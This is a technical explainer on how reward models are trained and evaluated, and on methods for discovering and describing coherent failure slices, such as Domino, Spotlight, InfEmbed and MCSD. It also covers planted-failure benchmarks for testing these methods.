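# Finding coherent failure slices in reward models, and what natural language descriptions miss

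## Reward models, slices and descriptions

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to measure how good the answer is. Language model developers train reward models on people's choices between two answers. They then use the scores in place of human judgments, because people can't judge every answer that a training run produces. Some papers call reward models preference models.

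Reward models' mistakes tend to cluster. A model may judge most answers well but still go wrong on one kind of prompt or answer. Researchers call such a group of prompts or answers a slice, and they have built algorithms that look for slices full of failures and try to describe each one in words. The descriptions matter because an audit usually ends in a written list of findings, and a failure that nobody can describe may be left out.

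### Training on pairs, and what the scores are for

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers, with the better answer marked. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the other, which names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones.

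The reward model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a score, r. Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability. Suppose answer a scores 2.0 and answer b scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose a about 82% of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the annotator chose a and 1.70 if the annotator chose b. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty small.

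The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, and a score has no meaning on its own. Each comparison stays within one prompt, so the formula doesn't relate the scores for one prompt to the scores for another. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It is still used at industrial scale. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model of this kind, built from a language model with 72 billion parameters and trained with a single pass through the human preference data.

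In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without updating the model. The developer can show that answer to a user or use it as a new training example, which is called rejection sampling. Developers also use the scores to filter data. All three uses select for high scores, so they also select for answers that the reward model overrates, and one badly overrated answer among 64 candidates is enough to change which one the developer keeps.

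### What an average hides

The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Which answer counts as better depends on a reference, which may be a human label, a checkable answer or another model's judgment. Random guessing would get 50%. Suppose a model reaches 85% on a test set of 1,000 pairs.

| Group | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
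|---|---|---|---|
| One small group | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| All other pairs | 900 | 805 | 89.4% |
| Whole test set | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |

The model does worse than chance on the small group, which makes up a tenth of the pairs but accounts for 55 of the 150 errors. A model that was 85% accurate on every group would have the same overall accuracy.

Published results also show that a reward model can score much lower in one domain than it does on average. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in six domains. In five of them the model picks the one right answer out of four, so chance is 25%. QRM-Gemma-2-27B averaged 76.7 over the six domains but scored 37.2 on precise instruction following, where prompts carry demands such as avoiding the letter u. Even the leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 and scored 66.3 there. These gaps are visible because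 Malik and colleagues chose the domains in advance, and the results give no separate score for a weak group that nobody thought of.

The name for this problem, hidden stratification, comes from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network that looked for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and then labelled which pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The network's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure mostly reflected the cases with drains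 because they made up 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network had apparently learned to treat the drain as a sign of the disease, and it did worst on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the phenomenon hidden stratification: a class contains unlabelled subsets on which performance differs. They also tried to find the subsets without a radiologist, using a simple clustering algorithm to group the images by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same procedure found no useful split. The problem has persisted since 2019. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that averages hide failures on particular findings in newer models that take both images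 and text.

The vocabulary settled a little later. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a search algorithm of the same name, defines a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute. A failure slice is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than on the data as a whole. Investigators choose how large the gap must be and what to compare the slice with. *Domino* compares a slice with everything outside it, and its experiments with trained models required a gap of 10 points of accuracy. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compares a slice with the whole population. For the small group in the table, the gap is 44 points to the data outside it and 40 points to the whole, so the choice hardly matters. But for a slice that covers half the data, the gap to the outside is twice the gap to the whole.

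### Worse, coherent, describable

Eyuboglu and colleagues say that the model should do badly on a discovered slice and that the slice should be coherent, by which they mean that it should "align closely with a human-understandable concept". Coherence in this sense requires both that the slice's members belong together and that a short phrase describes what they have in common. Neither of these guarantees the other.

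A slice with low accuracy is easy to construct. Grouping all 150 errors from the table gives a slice with 0% accuracy, but we learn nothing from it. Algorithms designed to find coherent slices still produce some incoherent ones. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, demonstrates their method on a car detector. It shows slices of car interiors, vintage trucks and police vehicles, but also one whose images seem to have nothing in common.

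Coherence is harder to define, and most attempts rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a neural network computes for a text or an image. The network is trained to give similar items embeddings that are close together, so the distance between two embeddings can serve as a measure of similarity. For a preference pair, subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list that represents how the two answers differ.

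Yu and colleagues use embeddings to define coherence without any human concept. They link each item in the data to its nearest neighbours and count how many links, on average, a member of the slice has to other members. *CB-SLICE* (2026) separately measures whether the members lie close together and whether the model errs on them in the same way. So "coherent" can mean that a slice's members share a human concept, share a kind of error or lie close together, and a slice can be coherent in one of these senses but not another.

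A description is a short statement, in ordinary language, of what a slice's members share. A good one would let someone who has never seen the slice pick out its members from a larger set of examples. Eyuboglu and colleagues concede that people may struggle to name the shared attribute even when a slice matches a concept. A description can also be accurate without identifying what causes the failures. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap in pneumothorax detection between male and female patients and found no significant gap once the data were balanced for chest drains. "Worse for one sex" was a true description, but chest drains explained much of the gap.

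Reward models provide an example of a coherent group with worse performance that no obvious short phrase about the text picks out. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used PRISM, a dataset of about 58,000 preference pairs with answers from 21 language models. They trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from five, so they could compare how the reward model handled a pair when it had trained on it and when it had not. They then looked for features of a pair that predicted the outcome.

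One of the strongest was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned something like a ranking of the writers. Their performance dropped substantially on unseen pairs where the person had gone against this ranking and chosen an answer from a writer that usually lost, and it dropped most for the least-liked writers. These pairs are coherent in the sense that their errors seem to share a cause. But the writer's name appears only in the metadata, so the reward model can infer it only from the writer's style. The phrase "the usual loser won" describes these pairs, but applying it requires the metadata. Listing the stylistic habits of all 21 language models instead would make for a long description.

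The example is not conclusive, because the results are associations. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the pairs their reward models got right only after training on them often had very brief winning answers. Some of the losing writers may just be terse, in which case "short answers" would describe part of the slice. Still, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report related evidence from stronger reward models. They calculated how much more probable an answer is under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated that quantity with the scores of five reward models. The correlations were weak, averaging around 0.1 in magnitude, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This quantity has to be computed from several language models, and no everyday adjective seems to describe it.

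### From numbers to phrases

Each number in an embedding mixes many properties, so no single number measures politeness, for example. Closeness between embeddings can therefore show that some answers belong together without showing why. A common tool for finding properties that can be described in words is the sparse autoencoder. This small network rewrites an embedding as a set of features, nearly all of them zero for any given item, and then rebuilds the embedding from the few that are active. Because only a few can be active at once, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

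Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply this to the difference between the embeddings of two answers. Their autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. To name a feature, they show a language model five pairs on which the feature has large values and ask what distinguishes the two answers. They then have a second language model apply the proposed name, such as "uses emojis", to 300 other pairs on which the feature is active, and they keep the name only if that model's verdicts correlate significantly with the feature's values.

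The names are convenient but less precise than they look. Movva and colleagues warn that a short description will rarely capture a feature fully, and a significant correlation is only a modest test of a description. They also chose 32 features partly because larger sets contained more redundant and less interpretable ones, so interpretability helped determine what the vocabulary could contain. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), where the autoencoder is part of the reward model, one feature's label, "ethical considerations", groups together privacy, respect and responsible communication.

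### A failure slice is not a bias

A failure slice is a set of cases. A bias is a tendency, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define it as a consistent and undesirable preference of a reward model. Their definition starts from an attribute, meaning a description of some feature of a text together with a yes-or-no test for whether a text has it. They take an answer and have a language model rewrite it into two versions that differ, as far as possible, in that attribute alone. Such a couple is a counterfactual pair. The strength of the reward model's preference for attribute A is the average difference in score:

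R(A) = average of [r(answer with A) − r(answer without A)]

If R(A) is above zero but a judge model, used in place of a person, picks the version with A less than half the time, A counts as a bias.

A reward model can have a bias that produces no failure slice. Wang and colleagues found that the Skywork model at the top of RewardBench 2 often gives a higher score to an answer with triple spacing between its words. Ordinary answers are not spaced this way, so an ordinary test set contains few or no pairs in which the bias could cause an error, and accuracy does not fall. A bias can also be too small to change the model's choices in a test set. If the better answer leads by 1.5 and the attribute adds 0.4 to the worse answer's score, the better answer still ranks higher.

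Conversely, a reward model can fail on a slice without consistently favouring any attribute. For example, if its scores do not respond to whether an answer obeys an instruction to avoid the letter u, its accuracy on prompts with that instruction falls to about chance. This may partly explain QRM-Gemma-2-27B's score of 37.2% on precise instruction following, but a benchmark score cannot show whether the model's scores are insensitive to the instructions or favour some other attribute.

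The two often go together, and then one bias can produce both a good slice and a bad one. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 70% of pairs and a reward model always does. Its accuracy is 70% overall, 100% where people chose the longer answer and 0% where they chose the shorter one. Verhoeven and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Their reward models did well on unseen pairs in which the more complex answer had won, but largely had to memorise the exceptions.

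Some biases appear only on a slice of the prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the Skywork model had no preference for answers formatted as lists on a broad mixture of prompts, but a strong preference for them on requests for how-to guides to everyday tasks.

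## How slice discovery methods work

Slice discovery methods differ mainly in what they search. Early methods search the columns of a table. Many later ones search an embedding for regions with a lot of errors and name them afterwards, while others start with a vocabulary and consider only slices it can express. Each choice rules out some failures before the search begins. Researchers developed most of the embedding and vocabulary methods for image classifiers and tested them on text only as a side experiment, if at all.

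### Searching a table

If the data form a table, with a row for each example and columns such as the language of the prompt and the length of the answer, a slice can be defined by a condition on the columns, such as "language is Spanish and length is under 50 words". *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes Slice Finder, which has two ways to search for conditions with high error. It can train a decision tree, which splits the rows on one column at a time, or it can search a lattice of conditions, starting with single conditions and moving on to combinations.

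Twenty columns with five values each give 100 single conditions but 142,500 combinations of three. Some of these will look bad by chance, so Slice Finder includes a control for false discoveries. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) speeds up the search. Adding a condition never makes a slice larger, so once a slice is too small, the algorithm can skip everything inside it. SliceLine also prunes on errors and scores, and it does the counting with matrix operations. Sagadeeva and Boehm found that this makes an exact search feasible even on data too large for one machine's memory. *AutoSlicer* (2022) sets a maximum number of conditions, a minimum slice size and a threshold for statistical significance.

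Apache's implementation of SliceLine takes a matrix of features and a list of errors. It doesn't use the text, so it can't find a failure defined by a property that has no column in the matrix. In the PRISM preference data, a table search could have found the pairs won by a writer who usually loses, but only if someone had already thought to add a column for that.

### Searching an embedding

Images and free text rarely come with useful metadata columns, so embedding methods look for slices in a neural network's activations. A group that nobody has labelled may still occupy its own region there.

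Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) built GEORGE on this idea in *No Subclass Left Behind*. GEORGE takes the activations of a trained classifier's last hidden layer and usually compresses them with UMAP, which reduces a long list of numbers to a few while trying to keep neighbours together. It then clusters each class separately. Standard clustering often missed small groups, which are often the ones the classifier handles badly, so GEORGE deliberately makes too many clusters and filters out the spurious ones. Finally, it trains a new classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster. Across four image tasks, this cut the error rate on the worst true subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% when training used the true subclass labels.

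Sohoni and colleagues argue for using the classifier's own activations. The classifier computes its prediction from them, so two subclasses of one class with identically distributed activations would have the same accuracy. If their accuracy differs, their activations must be distributed differently. That difference may still be too small for a clustering algorithm to detect, and a person may not be able to say what it is.

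GEORGE only subdivides existing classes, so it cannot return one slice that spans several. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, dropped that restriction. Their method searches the activations for a single ball in which the average loss, the training penalty on an example, is as high as possible. An example with activations x gets a weight that falls with its distance from the centre μ:

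k = max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0)

The number τ sets how narrow the ball is. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum S. Without that minimum, the ball would shrink onto the single worst example. The search begins with a ball that covers all the data and gradually tightens it. To find another slice, the algorithm reduces the losses of the examples it has just covered and runs again.

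In an experiment on text, d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on a sentiment classifier trained on English, using 20,000 Amazon reviews and setting S to 5% of the data. The first slice consisted of reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently called negative. The second held long-winded reviews of novels, and the third held reviews that mentioned customer service and returned products. Sorting the reviews by loss mostly brought up ones whose star rating contradicted their text, so searching for a region was useful. But the patterns were hard to see by reading, and the researchers had to compare how often words occurred inside and outside each slice. On a question-answering dataset, they found little structure beyond broad topics.

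Spotlight cannot return a failure much smaller than S, or group two distant regions into one slice. d'Eon and colleagues also warn that a biased embedding can hide a problem. Their example is a classifier of land birds and water birds that has learned to recognise the background instead of the bird. Its activations mostly encode the background, so a spotlight could hardly isolate one type of bird. I think this is compatible with the argument for GEORGE, despite the apparent contradiction, once we take the class labels into account.

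GEORGE searches each class separately. Among the water birds, the classifier fails on those with land backgrounds, and the activations separate these from the other water birds. Spotlight searches all classes together, so its "land" region mixes a few water birds that the classifier gets wrong with many land birds that it gets right.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, which takes its features from a second classifier trained to withstand small deliberate changes to an image. Individual features of such robust networks are easier to visualise. For each class, Barlow keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier under study makes an error, then fits a decision tree at most three levels deep. Each branch ends in a rule, and Barlow reports the error rate of the images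 that satisfy the rule and the share of all errors that they account for.

The classifier's error rate on images of purses was 31%. Among those where one feature had a low value, the error rate was 42%, and these images contained 64% of the errors. Visualisations suggested that the feature responds to buckles, so the classifier seems to make more errors on purses without them. The slice contains nearly half of the purse images, and its error rate is only 11 points above the rate for all purses. Barlow scores each feature on its own before it builds the tree, so it can miss a failure that depends on two features together when neither predicts errors alone.

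Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, noticed that few methods searched in a low-dimensional space, although clustering is generally easier there. For each image in a given class, their method, PlaneSpot, compresses the classifier's activations to two numbers and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by an adjustable weight. It fits Gaussian clusters to these three numbers and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. If the two-dimensional map places different kinds of images close together, PlaneSpot can separate them only by the classifier's confidence.

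| Method | Embedding | Compression | Grouping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The classifier's own activations | UMAP, usually to one or two numbers | Clusters within each class |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own activations | None | One ball with high average loss, then another |
| Barlow | Activations of a separate robust classifier | The 20 most informative features | Decision tree of at most three levels |
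| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own activations | scvis, to two numbers | Gaussian clusters, with confidence as a third number |
| Domino | CLIP, trained on images and text | PCA, to 128 numbers | Gaussian clusters that also model labels and predictions |

### Domino step by step

Domino first embeds the data. Eyuboglu and colleagues wanted slices to come with descriptions, so for photographs they used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs that places an image close to a sentence describing it. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, they trained similar networks on the medical data and the doctors' reports. When an embedding is long, Domino compresses it to 128 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

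The second step fits what Eyuboglu and colleagues call an error-aware mixture model. The model treats each example as a draw from one of 25 clusters. Each cluster has a Gaussian cloud of embeddings, a mix of true labels and a mix of predictions. The fit maximises the log-likelihood

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here i indexes the examples and j indexes the clusters. P(j) is the weight of cluster j, z is an embedding, y is the true label and ŷ is the classifier's prediction. The algorithm alternates between calculating how strongly each example belongs to each cluster and adjusting the clusters to fit their members.

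The exponent γ controls how much weight labels and predictions get relative to the embedding. Suppose a misclassified point lies midway between two clusters of equal weight and identical shape. Both clusters give its true label the same probability, but the first gives the wrong prediction a probability of 0.8 and the second only 0.1. With γ = 0, labels and predictions have no effect, and the point belongs to each cluster with probability 0.5. With γ = 1, it belongs to the first with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 0.89.

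Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which makes the odds in favour of the first cluster 8 to the power of 10, or about a billion to one. The embedding can still offset odds that large, because small differences across its 128 numbers add up. Suppose the point sits at the centre of the second cluster instead, and each of its 128 numbers is only 0.57 standard deviations from the centre of the first. The embedding then favours the second cluster by about a billion to one, and the two effects cancel. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that simply appending the loss to the embedding often failed, probably because the other dimensions outweighed it.

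A high γ favours slices full of errors but may make them less coherent. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when slices look incoherent and raise it when they contain too few errors. Domino also starts the fit from clusters that each contain almost entirely one type of outcome, such as false positives, and returns the clusters where labels and predictions differ most. Selecting for errors in this way can exaggerate a failure. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would make the classifier appear to fail on all such images.

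In the third step, Domino finds a phrase to describe each slice. It averages the embeddings of the slice's members, weighted by how strongly each belongs to the slice, and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. Without the subtraction, the best match for a slice of unusual cars might be "car". Domino then takes the dot product of the result with the embedding of each phrase on a list prepared in advance, and returns the phrase with the highest value.

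Domino can describe a slice only with phrases from its list. For the ImageNet photographs, each phrase was "a photo of" followed by one of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. A slice of cars photographed from the inside could at best get a word like "interior", and a slice that needed two words could not get both. For portraits, a language model filled in the gaps in about thirty templates, and Eyuboglu and colleagues kept the 10,000 most plausible results. Longer phrases can make little sense. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) gives the example "a photo of setup by banana", which it says methods that slice first and describe later can produce.

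Domino cannot separate examples that CLIP embeds close together and for which the classifier gives similar predictions. Its model also assigns each example to one slice, even when overlapping failures would describe the data better. Domino needs categorical predictions, so it does not apply directly to a model that outputs a score.

### Wrong for the same reason

All of these methods group examples that some network represents similarly. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a slice as coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", and its method looks for that reason in the training data. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example would change if developers removed one training example and retrained the model. Repeating this for every training example gives the test example a profile, and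 two errors count as having the same reason if their profiles are similar.

An influence profile contains one number for each training example, which is too many to cluster easily. InfEmbed therefore computes a shorter influence embedding for each example, typically of 100 numbers. The dot product of a training example's embedding and a test example's embedding estimates the training example's influence on the test example. InfEmbed then clusters the test examples' embeddings with K-means, which divides points into K groups around K centres.

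For a classifier's last layer, the similarity between two examples reduces to a simple product:

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

The x terms are the activations, the y terms are the true labels written as zeros and a one, and the p terms are the predicted probabilities. If there are two classes and the classifier gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9, y − p is (0.9, −0.9). A second example with the same error makes the first bracket 1.62, and one with the opposite error makes it −1.62. If the second example has the same label but the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, the bracket is only 0.09. Errors therefore group together when the inputs look alike and the classifier errs in the same direction, without anyone having to choose a γ.

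On ImageNet, InfEmbed found 25 slices with at least 25 images each and an accuracy of 40% or less. One of them combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that did most harm to this slice all showed clock hands, which the classifier apparently confuses with snakes. The slice has a plausible common cause that few people would have thought to check, but the description "snakes and clocks" leaves it out.

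Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. The classifier made 475 errors on 7,600 stories. Nine slices, each with an accuracy of 10% or less, held 452 stories. The classifier got only 3% of these right, so the nine slices contained more than 90% of its errors. In one slice, it labelled all 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they named countries. Another contained 139 stories, mostly about technology companies, whose labels may be wrong.

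InfEmbed uses the true label and the prediction to form its groups, so a slice with 0% accuracy doesn't mean the classifier gets every business story about a foreign country wrong. To find that out, someone would have to collect such stories without looking at the classifier's errors.

In tests with planted slices, InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and failure type. On a second benchmark, it found 91% of the planted failures, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but 15% of the slices it proposed were false, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. InfEmbed needs the model's gradients and training data, which outside auditors often lack. Because it groups by cause, it will tend to split a slice that people would regard as one concept if the errors in it have different causes.

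### Close together on a graph

Manifold compactness, the measure from Yu and colleagues, counts links between neighbouring examples. It assumes that data lie on a curved surface within the embedding space, so straight-line distance can be misleading, while a chain of near neighbours follows the surface. In a set of celebrity portraits, the embeddings of blond men had a higher variance than those of blond people in general (39.6 against 36.2), even though blond men are the narrower group. Compactness rose whenever Yu and colleagues moved from a broad group to a narrower one.

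Their algorithm, MCSD, makes compactness part of the goal of the search. It gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where l is the loss on an example and q is 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 otherwise. The first sum rewards errors and the second rewards links inside the slice, with λ setting the balance. The weights may add up to at most a fixed share α of the data, and the examples with the highest weights become the slice. To find a second slice, Yu and colleagues remove the first and run the algorithm again.

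On planted slices, 47% to 61% of MCSD's top ten examples belonged to the right slice, depending on the type of failure, and it led Domino by about 9 to 11 points. This matters because MCSD maximises compactness, so its good compactness scores are weak evidence that it finds the right slices.

Yu and colleagues also ran MCSD on a classifier of toxic online comments. The classifier recognised 61% of toxic comments overall but only 25% of those in MCSD's slice, compared with 46% to 56% in the slices from Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot. To describe the slice, they gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from the toxic comments as a whole. ChatGPT's description mentioned historical and ethical discussion, criticism of conservatism and a defence of marginalised groups. Yu and colleagues checked the slice, agreed that most of its comments were positive about minority groups, and concluded that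 the classifier tends to overlook toxicity in such comments. That is plausible, but the description was based on only ten comments from the slice. A stronger test would use the description to select new comments and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

MCSD takes losses as input, so it also works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues used it on a system that detects pedestrians and traffic lights, and it returned night scenes. Its main limitation is that α fixes the size of the slice, so the algorithm returns a slice of that size even if the real failure is smaller, larger or absent. It also tends to select one dense region over a failure spread thinly across many kinds of input.

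### Starting from words

The remaining methods choose a vocabulary before they look for failures. HiBug2 does so by turning images into a table. It prompts GPT for attributes of the main object, the background or the image as a whole. To find them, GPT either compares pairs of images or suggests what might make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT then lists possible values for each attribute and assigns one to every image.

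From there, HiBug2 searches much as the table methods do. It combines attributes, drops combinations with fewer than ten images, and removes slices on which the model does better than on the broader slices that contain them. For combinations of four attributes, this search was about 510 times faster than trying every combination. A slice counts as a failure if performance on it is at least 20 points below the overall level. In images of five kinds of bear, Chen and colleagues found 1,086 such slices for one classifier, including white teddy bears with nothing in their paws, which the classifier confused with polar bears.

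Every one of these slices has a description by construction, but many of the slices must overlap and some will have low accuracy only by chance, so a thousand descriptions amount to fewer than a thousand separate findings. If a classifier were 78% accurate on every kind of image, about one in twenty slices of ten images would score at least 20 points below that by chance. Chen and colleagues accept that GPT sometimes assigns a wrong value, and argue that a few errors hardly change a slice's average. That is reasonable for a large slice, but in a slice of ten, two wrongly included images can change the accuracy by 20 points.

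Chen and colleagues showed that the descriptions are useful. When they added 500 training images chosen to match the worst slices, the bear classifier's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%. A vocabulary also makes it possible to propose slices that the validation data don't contain, which an embedding method cannot do because it only groups examples it already has. HiBug2 proposes these slices by swapping one value in a known failure slice for a similar one, or by asking GPT where the model is likely to fail. In all three tasks, the models did worse on the proposed slices than they did overall, with drops ranging from 7.6% to 64.6%. But HiBug2 cannot find a failure if GPT never suggests the relevant attribute, or if no combination of attribute values picks out the right images.

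*What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes methods for "language-based error explainability" that start from a fixed set of sentences, such as "an image taken at night". The methods first divide the images into easy and hard ones, using the model's confidence if there are no labels. They then cluster the two sets separately in a CLIP-style embedding, pair each hard cluster with the nearest easy one, and keep the sentences that fit the hard cluster better than the easy one. One version closely resembles Domino's third step but uses the easy cluster's average instead of the class average.

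Comparing a hard cluster with its nearest easy cluster is meant to remove what is merely typical of the images, but it can also remove the cause of the failure. Csurka and colleagues tested a model that labels each pixel of a street scene. The model was trained on clear daytime images and did worse at night on one test set. A baseline that picked the closest sentences found "taken at night". The versions that compared clusters missed it because the nearest easy clusters also contained night scenes. They often returned fog or rain instead, which appeared in the hard images but lowered performance too little to meet the researchers' threshold. When Csurka and colleagues divided the images by measured performance instead of confidence, these versions did recover the night-time sentences. Dividing by confidence also places the model's confident errors among the easy images.

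The choice of sentences also affected the results. One set, derived from a dataset's annotations, mostly named objects and could not describe the hard clusters in enough detail. A much larger set from a language model contained many variations on one idea, such as "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight". Each cluster always gets three sentences, so these variations could take up more than one of its places, and a cluster that no sentence fits well still gets three.

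## Tests with planted failures

Slice discovery methods are hard to score on an ordinary model because nobody has a complete list of the model's failures. Researchers therefore build a model that fails on a slice they chose, run the method without revealing that slice, and compare the output with what they planted. Nearly all such tests use images. Two of the most thorough date from 2022 and 2023. Their scores are out of date because they describe old methods applied to small classifiers, but the patterns behind the scores are more likely to still hold.

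### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a model and at least one planted slice. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and 12-second recordings of brain activity. They defined the slices using the labels or class hierarchies that came with the data.

They planted failures in three ways. To make a slice rare, they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class. To create a correlation, they selected data in which the target usually appeared with something else, such as birds with sky. A classifier trained on such data may learn to detect sky and then report birds where there are none. To create noisy labels, they mislabeled up to 30% of a subclass.

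A classifier trained on these data may also have failures that nobody planted, and the test would wrongly penalize a method that found one. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated some classifiers. They drew the predictions at random, with extra errors inside the planted slice and the other errors scattered across the rest of the data.

Their main measure is precision-at-10, the share of a proposed slice's top ten examples that belong to the planted slice. The method ranks examples by how strongly they belong to each slice it proposes, and the score comes from the proposed slice that matches best. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

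Domino's performance depends partly on the embedding. On photographs with simulated classifiers, its mean precision-at-10 was 0.57 with CLIP and about 0.48 with a network trained on images alone. A network with random weights still gave about 0.34, more than half the CLIP score, probably because Domino also uses the labels and predictions, which narrow the search considerably. With real classifiers, CLIP did no better than the image-only network, but both beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 points. That gap was much smaller on correlation slices, which makes sense because a classifier that uses sky to detect birds has to represent sky.

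On rare and noisy slices in photographs, Domino's clustering step scored 0.64, about double GEORGE's score with the same embeddings. On correlation slices, it scored lower than a baseline that does no clustering and only sorts examples into the cells of a confusion matrix, so that all false positives form one slice and all false negatives another. The baseline probably works because a strong correlation tends to produce one kind of error. If a classifier predicts a bird whenever there is sky, most of its false positives show sky without birds, so clustering them adds little.

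For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues also checked how high Domino ranked the right description, meaning the planted slice's name or a synonym.

| Type of planted slice | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

So for 43% to 51% of the slices, the right phrase was not among the ten, and for the rest, a reader would still have had to pick it out from nine others.

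### Counting misses and false alarms

A method can have perfect precision-at-10 and still mislead. Plumb and colleagues cite an example from the Domino paper in which the planted slice was people wearing glasses and the returned images showed men wearing glasses. Every image was a correct match, but an auditor might conclude that the classifier had a gender bias.

Plumb and colleagues built a stricter test called SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and varies features such as colour, size and texture. A classifier predicts whether each picture contains a square. A planted slice is a combination of five to seven features, for example a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. Because SpotCheck generates every picture from a known list of features, Plumb and colleagues could check that the classifier had the failures they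 intended and no others. Its accuracy was 99% outside the planted slices and close to zero inside them.

They got this clean result by giving every training picture in a planted slice the wrong label. When only half the labels were wrong, the classifier learned the intended failures in 36 of 50 attempts, and when 30% were wrong, it learned them in only five. Leaving the slice out of the training data never worked. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that failures in ordinary models are unlikely to come from wholesale mislabelling, and they leave open whether planted failures differ from natural ones in ways that matter.

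SpotCheck's term for a failure slice is "blindspot". Blindspot precision is the share of a proposed group that lies inside a given planted slice. If this share is at least a threshold, here 0.8, the group belongs to that slice. Blindspot recall is the share of the planted slice contained in the groups that belong to it, taken together. If recall is also at least 0.8, the method has covered the slice. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that the method covers, and the false discovery rate is the share of proposed groups that belong to no planted slice.

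Suppose a classifier fails on 100 images of zebras and 50 images of elephants with people, and a method proposes three non-overlapping groups.

| Group | Images | Zebras | Elephants with people | Other | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0.90 (zebras) |
| B | 45 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 0.89 (zebras) |
| C | 60 | 15 | 40 | 5 | 0.67 (elephants) |

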